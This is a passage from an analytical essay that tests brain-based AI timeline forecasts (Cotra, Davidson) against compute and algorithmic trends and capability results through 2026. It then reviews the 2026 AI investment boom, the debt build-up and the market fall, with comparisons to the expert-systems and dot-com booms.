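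Admitting more uncertainty does not by itself favour an earlier date. Barnett thought Cotra's forecast of hardware prices was too optimistic, which would mean AI arrives later. Hobbhahn expected faster algorithmic progress and, after further discussion, moved his median for AGI to 2030 or earlier.

### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's calculation, algorithms and chips improve at rates that do not depend on what AI can do. Her colleague Tom Davidson changed this in a 2023 model, in which AI begins to do some of the research before it can do all of it. This speeds up improvements in algorithms and hardware, and the more capable AI that results does more of the research. As AI becomes more useful, it also attracts more investment.

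When AI speeds up AI research, later progress comes faster than earlier progress. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles every two years when people do all the research. If AI then doubles the pace of that research, the next doubling takes one year, and the resulting AI may shorten the one after that. The effect is smaller if researchers have already found the easiest improvements, or if experiments must wait for scarce chips.

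According to Astral Codex Ten, adding this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's model still compared the computation AI needs with the computation developers can afford, so it still relied on an estimate of how much AI needs. It also required an estimate of how much partly capable AI speeds up research, and in 2023 there was little experience to base that on.

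## 2020 to December 2026: the brain-based forecasts against what happened

Cotra and Davidson had to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need and how fast developers would get it. By 2025 there were five years of data on the second question. John Crox compared the two forecasts with figures from Epoch AI, and Scott Alexander used the comparison in his February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year.

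### Growth in compute and algorithms

Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress, which the forecasts assumed would be about 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI's figure was about 200 per cent, a threefold gain every year. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation, but they ignored that developers were running training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, training compute could grow more slowly after 2027.

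Cotra had relied on a study of how little computing newer networks needed to match AlexNet at labelling photographs. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had also adjusted the study's rate downwards, which made the error worse.

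The forecast date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives Cotra's median requirement for human-level AI as 10^35, a trillion times more. Starting from 2020, effective compute would grow that much by about 2042 at 3.6 times a year, or by about 2032 at 10.7 times a year. This is an illustration, not what the full models predict. Cotra's median was later, at 2052, because she spread her estimate over many possible requirements and capped both spending and algorithmic progress.

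Estimates of algorithmic progress have not settled since. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of roughly three to four times a year, although one is a guess by Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists central estimates from 3 to 20 times a year. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The table applies some of these rates to the same twelve powers of ten.

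| Rates | Computation, growth per year | Algorithms, gain per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to cover twelve powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson, in Crox's comparison | 2.8 (implied) | 1.3 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Epoch AI's figures, in Crox's comparison | 3.6 | 3 | 10.7 | 12 |
| Slow algorithmic progress | 3.6 | 2 | 7.2 | 14 |
| Best guess in the newer review | 3.6 | 10 | 36 | 8 |
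| Very fast algorithmic progress | 3.6 | 50 | 180 | 5 |

The growth in computation is less uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that it has been about fivefold a year for the largest language models since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of four to six times. Crox used a lower figure, perhaps because it also reflects projections of what companies will do next.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of ability, finding the models that reached it, and calculating how fast the computation they needed fell over time. There are often only a few such models, so one unusual pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that improvement every month for a year would multiply efficiency by 5^12, or about 244 million, which is implausible. One objection to the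 post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* was that its high estimate depended on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers had used a great deal of computation to compensate for inefficient methods.

It is also unclear how much of the progress comes from algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI offers two explanations. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text and text that other models wrote for training, so models learn more from the same computation. And some improvements raise efficiency more in larger models. In one set of experiments, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM, an older kind of language network, at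 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but even the largest experiments used at least 100,000 times less computation than that.

The second explanation is a problem for both forecasts because they use effective compute, which treats computation and algorithms as separate factors. If a better design helps mainly at large scale, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from building bigger models, and it would slow down if training runs stopped growing. Better data might still help in that case. Cotra's basic idea of adding up steady trends in computation and efficiency has worked well so far, but the trends may not be independent enough to project for decades.

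### Testing the lifetime anchor

Cotra's simplest anchor was the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, which she put at 10^24 FLOP. Developers passed that amount by 2023.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of one lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | About 10^23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Nearly 10^27 | Nearly 1,000 |

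The figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from the New York Times, as cited by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter post *AI*. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, by December 2025 a single data centre could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month, which is enough computation for about 400 of Cotra's lifetimes.

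None of these models could do everything an adult can. So either today's methods learn much less from each operation than a brain does, or the brain does more than 10^15 FLOP/s. Raising the brain estimate to 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, would still leave the anchor too low, since a lifetime would then take 10^26 FLOP and Grok 4 used five times that. Only an extreme estimate, such as 10^21 FLOP/s, would make the anchor fit these results, by raising a lifetime to 10^30 FLOP.

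Cotra had expected the plain figure to be too low, and her allowances raised it to a median of 10^28 FLOP. That median assumes 2020 methods, so it should be compared with effective compute. If algorithms improved threefold a year for six years, they became about 730 times more efficient, and GPT-6 Astra's training was worth about 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, or 70 times the adjusted median. Even at twofold a year, it would be six times the median. Events have supported Cotra's decision to give the lifetime anchor only a 5 per cent probability.

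The same arithmetic is less conclusive for Cotra's next anchor, a brain-sized network with a short horizon, which had a median of 10^31 FLOP. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, developers are still about 14 times short of it. If they have improved tenfold a year, GPT-6 Astra's training was worth about 10^33 FLOP, 100 times the median. Whether this anchor has also been too low therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers cannot estimate precisely. Either rate would also exceed some of Cotra's caps on algorithmic gains, since even threefold progress a year passes the lowest cap, a factor of 100, in a little over four years.

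Language models also learn from far more language than people do. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 350 million words over 32 years. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is about 3,000 times as many. This comparison leaves out what people learn by seeing, touching and moving.

Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the total computation of a human lifetime. This estimate assumes about six operations per token for each of its 70 billion weights. But a brain has over a thousand times more synapses than Chinchilla had weights, and Chinchilla was trained on thousands of times more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. The lifetime anchor leaves out the fact that two learners can use similar amounts of computation in very different ways.

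### What AI could do by late 2026

Progress has been fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that Epoch AI uses to test models. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic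 then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds with a given probability. Most of the forecasters whose predictions Todd scored expected models to reach three hours at an 80 per cent success rate by the end of 2026, but models reached that length in April.

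These tests favour work that a program can mark as right or wrong. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Real tasks were messier than METR's, and the ones that models could handle were much shorter. The length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI with 80 per cent success also grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026.

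Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried AI models on its own work. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. On 17 November Epoch AI published a trial of these two and four other models on real tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Forecasters from Moravec onwards mostly asked when machines would match people. There may be no single date, because machines have passed people in some kinds of work and remain behind in others. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't satisfy a small research organisation is hard to place on a scale that runs up to "human level". Cotra avoided part of this problem by asking about economic effects, but Todd notes that AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected.

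### Forecasting from measured performance

In 2020 AI could do almost none of a researcher's job, so nobody could plot a useful trend in how much of it AI could do. Forecasters could at least take a target number from biology. Once models began doing real work, forecasters could measure that work and extrapolate the trend.

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its original model used METR's task lengths to set the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the weakness of this approach is that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They came to prefer extrapolating estimates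 of how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

This group still measures progress in effective compute, as Cotra did, but estimates the required amount from the performance of existing systems instead of from the brain's speed and the time a child takes to grow up.

In November 2026 a METR report changed many of these forecasts. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there, measured by test scores, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

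This is evidence for the feedback loop that Davidson added to Cotra's model in 2023. As recently as February 2026, Alexander wrote that self-improvement had barely begun to have effects.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimate implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

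They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. When they ran their full model and kept only the results that matched METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold acceleration, the median was February 2027.

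The agreement provides less support than it seems to, because much of the evidence comes from one company. Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, saying the data could help competitors. The acceleration is also clear only when you include models that Anthropic has not released, so outsiders can't check it by testing public ones. Mother Jones quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as agreeing that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent.

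Extrapolations of performance can be too low or too high. Todd's review of 18 months of predictions found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts but far below the actual 94 per cent.

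He gave two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread how scores rise. When a score is very low, going from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so someone who expects the same gain in percentage points each year will predict too little during the steep part of the rise.

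This record is a good reason to take fast trends seriously, but it doesn't show that the dates for 2027 are right. Todd was mostly scoring tests and company results over a year or two. Replacing the best human researchers is harder to measure, and such dates can move quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

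### Whether the anchors were any use

Alexander thinks Cotra's method was sound but that one input, her estimate of algorithmic progress, made the answer wrong. She was right that AI would advance by using more computation, that spending would rise enormously and that progress would be steady enough to measure. On Astral Codex Ten he argues that correcting that input alone would have brought her date very close to those people gave in early 2026. He also thinks the choice of anchor mattered little, because the highest and lowest cancelled out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

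His critics see this as a fault. Averaging helps when several estimates of the same quantity have random errors. If someone multiplies five guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is usually wrong by a factor of less than five. But if the method of guessing has no connection with the real quantity, averaging more guesses doesn't help. The critics' favourite example is the evolution anchor, which consists mostly of the computation done by tiny worms. They see no reason why this should affect how much computation engineers need.

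The critics also think Yudkowsky was right that new methods would upset the calculation. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, which improves results by spending more computation on each question instead of on training. Alexander thinks this change is too small to be the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky expected. Epoch AI's figures partly support him, since early reasoning models were roughly ten times more efficient on two science and mathematics tests, which is only one of the twelve powers of ten. But Yudkowsky's broader claim that AI would come before the 2050s, by one route or another, looks right, and he made it without estimating how fast computers or brains are.

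Alexander conflates two measures when he tests the anchors. Cotra's horizon is how soon trainers can tell whether a change to the model helped, while METR measures the length of the tasks that the finished model can do. Alexander rules out the short-horizon anchor because METR has found that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But a model that learns mainly by predicting the next word can have a horizon of under a second in Cotra's sense and still complete a task that takes a person three hours. If anything, METR's results support the researchers who told Cotra that training on short tasks might be enough.

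With faster growth, the choice of anchor also matters less. Cotra's medians for short and long horizons are seven powers of ten apart, and effective compute would take nearly 13 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year, but about seven at 10.7-fold. If 10.7-fold annual growth could continue without limit from 2020, effective compute would reach even the evolution anchor's 10^41 in about 2037. Nostalgebraist's complaint that the forecast mostly restated Moore's law therefore applies even more to its assumption about algorithms.

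Crox's recalculation is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim that only one input was wrong. To bring Davidson's model up to date, he had to replace both the growth rates and the estimate of required training compute that came from biology. Alexander reports that the model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's figures, but the new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox got the rest of the change by cutting the required training compute from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He based the lower figure on a judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research.

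## 2022 to December 2026: record investment and the market fall

The growth in computation that upset Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts required new chips and data centres. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few very large companies bought most of these out of their own profits. In 2026 they spent more than their income and borrowed heavily. That autumn, investors began to doubt that the spending would pay off.

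### Spending, revenue and debt

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta and Microsoft are the largest "hyperscalers", companies that run vast data centres. In the third quarter of 2026 they made capital investments of over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expected to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times as much as in 2024.

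The table shows this spending alongside free cash flow, the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending. The cash figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report. The growth rates come from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German investors' guide.

| Company | Capital spending expected in 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Yearly growth in cloud revenue |
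|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $18.6 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | No figure |

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over in the same quarter of 2025, but were about $45 billion short in 2026. They planned to spend more in 2027. Bank of America estimated that the hyperscalers would spend up to $1,163 billion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

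Sales were also growing quickly. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, more than doubled its quarterly revenue to $115.8 billion. By the end of November, OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year. But these figures overlap, because the same dollar can count as revenue three times if a customer pays OpenAI, OpenAI pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company buys chips from Nvidia.

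The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, used a broader measure that covers all debt tied to advanced computing. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, reports that this debt reached $680 billion by October, about five times the total for 2023.

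Even larger commitments do not appear as debt. A hyperscaler can agree to lease a data centre from another company, which can then borrow against the promised payments. Under American accounting rules, a lease does not count as a liability until the asset comes into use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, gives the example of Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. A joint venture 80 per cent owned by the investment firm Blue Owl built it, so the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet. The European Central Bank (ECB) put such commitments at more than $4 trillion for eight companies in mid-2026. The Fed, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion for seven.

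Some of the money also returns to the investor as revenue. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a start-up that spends it all on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue, although nobody outside the arrangement has paid for anything. If the start-up fails, Nvidia loses both its investment and a customer. Nvidia does own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI chip rental company CoreWeave, all of which depend on large amounts of computing. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge.

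### Alarms that passed

Investors had been alarmed several times before. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones and reported a low training cost. Nvidia's shares fell sharply because investors thought AI might need fewer chips. That August, OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a larger advance. Soon afterwards, Senator wrote that GPT-5 had made it look less likely that building ever larger models would lead to AGI. He also cited a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95 per cent of companies' trial projects with generative AI were failing.

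In December 2025 the Bank of England compared American share prices to those before the dot-com crash of 2000, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. AI shares fell again in July 2026. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports that, in the Bank's view, investors worsened the fall by unwinding positions funded with borrowed money, but the fall did not spread to core markets.

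The four hyperscalers kept building despite these warnings. In January 2026 they planned to spend about $640 billion that year, and by July they had raised the figure to at least $720 billion. The warnings were therefore a poor guide to timing. But the companies also took on much more debt in those months, so there was little reason to ignore the next warning just because earlier ones had passed.

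### The fall from October to December 2026

Trouble started in October with the "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. At the end of the month the four hyperscalers published their results, and their combined market value fell by almost $900 billion. Alphabet had doubled its cloud revenue, but its shares dropped more than 12 per cent in a day. Its managers admitted that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot still earned less from advertising than ordinary search links.

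On 5 November, two days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, investors sold AI shares again. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4 per cent. Voters had backed limits on data centres. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) cites the bank UBS's estimate that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028.

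A week later Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid a personal scandal that drew scrutiny from lawmakers and regulators. Investors then hoped that Anthropic's flotation, its first sale of shares to the public and the largest flotation ever, would lift the market. The shares were priced at $83 and rose 17 per cent on their first day of trading, but fell back close to $83 on Friday 20 November. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* reports that the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, lost 10 per cent that week, its worst week since March 2020. Companies in the index lost over $4 trillion in value.

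Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the following Monday and its shares soared, but only for a day. By Wednesday 25 November the Nasdaq was briefly more than 20 per cent below its recent high, according to The Irish Times. Anthropic's shares dropped to just under $75, valuing the company at a little less than $1 trillion.

Lenders were worried as well. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone buying at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* puts the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 at almost 18 per cent, when ten-year American government bonds yielded 4.8 per cent. At that rate, CoreWeave would pay about $180 million a year in interest on each new billion dollars of debt. The yield suggests that investors thought default was a serious possibility. The cost of insuring against a default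 also reached records for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave, though for a company as profitable as Alphabet, a record does not mean that investors thought default was likely.

Markets were calmer at the start of December until the Wall Street Journal reported on OpenAI's sales. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* reports that sales had barely grown in two months and were nearly 20 per cent below the company's target for the quarter, largely because its new model, GPT-6.2, had started weakly. On Friday 4 December the Nasdaq fell 2.4 per cent to 24,187. It still ended the week 0.2 per cent higher, according to RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026).

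Companies that depend on OpenAI did much worse that day. CoreWeave lost 12 per cent and Oracle, which by some estimates has about half its order book with OpenAI, lost 9 per cent. Anthropic gained 4 per cent and reached a record high, according to the German investors' report *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026). Some investors evidently thought OpenAI was losing customers to a rival, which is a different worry from customers losing interest in AI.

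### Why prices fell

Reporters and analysts blamed the market fall on higher interest rates, debt, doubts about returns, the elections and the turmoil at Nvidia. The neoclouds were already falling in October, before the elections and Huang's resignation, so neither event can have started the decline. Huang's return did not end it. Derek Halpenny, an analyst at the bank MUFG, called that episode a sideshow to the problem of interest rates.

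The Fed had raised rates in September for the first time in over three years. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce what future profits are worth today. At 3 per cent a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $74 now, and at 5 per cent it is worth about $61. Both effects hit AI companies, because they had to borrow and their investors were counting on profits many years away.

Interest rates cannot fully explain the fall. On 4 December the yield on government bonds fell, which would normally help share prices, yet AI shares dropped. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* attributes the drop mainly to OpenAI's missed target and to pressure on Nvidia. Ten days earlier, shares in the server maker HPE had fallen 16 per cent in a day after the company raised its revenue forecast. The forecast did not reassure people who doubted that the data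 centres HPE supplies would pay for themselves.

### What the central banks warned about

The ECB's economists compared the shift to debt with both the dot-com and the subprime mortgage bubbles. They pointed to obligations that work like debt but aren't recorded as debt, money that companies pay out and then receive back as revenue, and loans that may outlast the equipment they bought. In December 2007 Citigroup had to take $49 billion of assets onto its balance sheet from investment vehicles designed to keep them off it. If AI companies' earnings disappoint, the economists expect hidden debts to appear gradually on the companies' balance sheets and their credit ratings to worsen.

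Infobae's *El BCE ve "paralelismos" entre el auge del endeudamiento de la IA* (2026) reports that the ECB warned the credit boom could end in excess capacity and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the world economy. Demand may grow a great deal and still fall short of the capacity companies have built. However, the ECB also found that the hyperscalers' earnings had so far broadly kept up with expectations.

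On 26 November the Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble more likely to spread. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, the Bank had so far found limited effects on other markets, and major share indices had fallen only about 4 to 6 per cent in three months. But some private lenders were becoming choosier about data-centre deals, as Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* notes.

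The largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, related financing vehicles and electricity companies, according to Fed figures cited in Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). In the survey published with the Fed's report, 87 per cent of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 per cent in the spring, though the survey had only 23 respondents.

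Central banks are responsible for financial stability, so their warnings are good evidence that AI's finances had become fragile, but the banks were not assessing whether the technology works.

### Comparison with the expert-systems boom

Senator presented his paper at the conference series that held the "dark ages" panel in 1984. The paper compares the AI boom of the 2020s with the one that followed XCON. The table uses his comparison and adds later figures.

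| | 1980s | 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments, start-up investors and companies building their own systems | Mainly a few very large companies and, increasingly, their lenders |
| Who uses the product | Specialists and staff at large organisations | 78 per cent of organisations, for at least one function, and the general public |
| What the hardware is for | Lisp machines, made in small numbers and bought mainly by research laboratories | Chips for training and running models, made by some of the world's richest companies and built into ordinary data centres |
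| What would have to fail | A small market for programs, and a few government projects | Customers' demand, or lenders' willingness to wait for it |

Research shifted even faster than investment did. Senator counted one paper with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title at the main American AI conference in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The first such conference, in 1980, had eight papers with "expert" in the title. A field that concentrates on one method is vulnerable if that method disappoints. This was also true in the 1980s, but researchers responded to the limits of expert systems by turning to machine learning.

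The hardware comparison is only partly reassuring. Makers of Lisp machines lost to companies with far more customers, and Nvidia now has that advantage. But most of its recent sales depend on AI, and if demand for AI fell, nobody would have another use for so many of its chips.

Senator's evidence about users is also mixed. Many organisations had adopted AI by 2025, but most trial projects were failing. A failed trial costs much less than an expert system did, because a company can try an existing model without first writing thousands of rules, and it can stop paying for the model just as easily.

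Senator hoped for realism, the slow deflation, and thought it the most likely of his three endings. Language models would then become components of larger systems, as rules did in Oracle's databases. Falling share prices and more expensive credit could instead lead to disillusionment, and then to a winter. In early December 2026, however, the hyperscalers were still planning to spend more the next year. Senator also did not rule out explosion, in which AI fulfills the hopes for it. The mathematical results of 2026, which came after he wrote, make that ending easier to believe.

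He also described how a winter could begin without AI disappointing anyone. Companies racing one another might release a system without understanding its risks and cause a disaster. Governments would then impose severe rules, and funding would disappear. The American elections showed a milder version of this political risk. Voters turned against data centres partly because the centres raised their electricity bills, and not because chatbots worked badly.

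### The dot-com comparison

Senator gives the internet as his example of explosion, but investors in internet companies lost fortunes when share prices collapsed in 2000. His endings can therefore happen together, since a technology may exceed its users' hopes even as many of its investors are ruined. The economist Paul Krugman doubts that the companies building data centres can capture enough of AI's economic benefits to cover their spending, however large those benefits turn out to be.

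Telephone and cable networks are a closer parallel to AI investment than websites are. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed to build networks well ahead of demand, and many went bankrupt. Demand later caught up, and other companies used the networks. Croucher uses this history to argue that a crash could be good for AI, because it would push companies towards uses that pay for themselves.

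The comparison is imperfect because many dot-com companies had no profits and some had no revenue, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have large profitable businesses besides AI. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that the Fed compared the data-centre boom with the one in telecommunications, but noted that the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had reduced their need to borrow, at least until 2026. This cash-flow advantage was shrinking each quarter.

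AI equipment also ages faster than cable. Nvidia's H100 chip does about ten times as many operations per second as its V100, introduced five years earlier. A company that bought idle V100s from a bankrupt owner would get much less for its money than one that bought idle cable. Buildings and power connections last longer, so part of the investment would still be useful after a crash. The ECB expects AI to need investment worth more than 3 per cent of American GDP every year from 2025 to 2032, considerably more than earlier innovations needed.

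### Whether a bust would become a winter

The case for expecting a winter starts with the cost of training. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, and companies have paid for this with budgets that now exceed their cash flow. If lenders refuse to lend more and budgets stop growing, training runs would grow only about 1.3-fold a year, assuming, as Cotra did, that the price of computation halves every two and a half years. Algorithms would still improve, but perhaps more slowly, because some of the best improvements seem to work mainly at large scale.

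The sponsors could also all leave together, as they did in the late 1980s. Hyperscalers, chip makers and AI companies buy from and partly own one another. OpenAI has promised to pay for enormous amounts of computing, which it can afford only if its sales keep rising quickly. If it cut those orders, Oracle and CoreWeave would lose income they need to repay their own debts, and lenders would examine every similar project more closely. Krugman expects that if an AI bubble burst, it would almost certainly cause a recession, with high unemployment for several years. Companies short of money might then cut their spending on AI even if they found it useful.

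An AI winter requires belief in AI to collapse along with its funding, but the models were still improving in late 2026 and customers were paying for them. Amazon's cloud business had $578 billion of unfilled orders, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Some of those orders came from AI companies that rely on investors, so they are weaker evidence of demand from end customers than they look. But expert-systems companies never had sales on anything like this scale, and a trained model keeps working after its maker goes bankrupt if another company buys and runs it.

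Slower spending might even make the boom last longer. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager whom Croucher quotes, expects it to leave the hyperscalers with more cash. Microsoft still had cash to spare in the third quarter, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta could stop losing cash by building less. The neoclouds cannot do the same, because they must keep paying interest on chips they have already bought.

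A bust would therefore most likely hurt the companies that borrowed most, and its main effect on research would probably be slower growth in the size of models. It would not necessarily resemble the AI winter of the 1990s. If the four largest hyperscalers cut their spending by two-thirds, they would still spend about $245 billion a year, roughly what they spent in 2024, in the middle of the boom. A winter would come only if the cuts lasted for years and customers stopped believing that better models were worth paying for. OpenAI's two flat months are too little evidence that customers have stopped believing this, especially since Anthropic's shares rose on the news.
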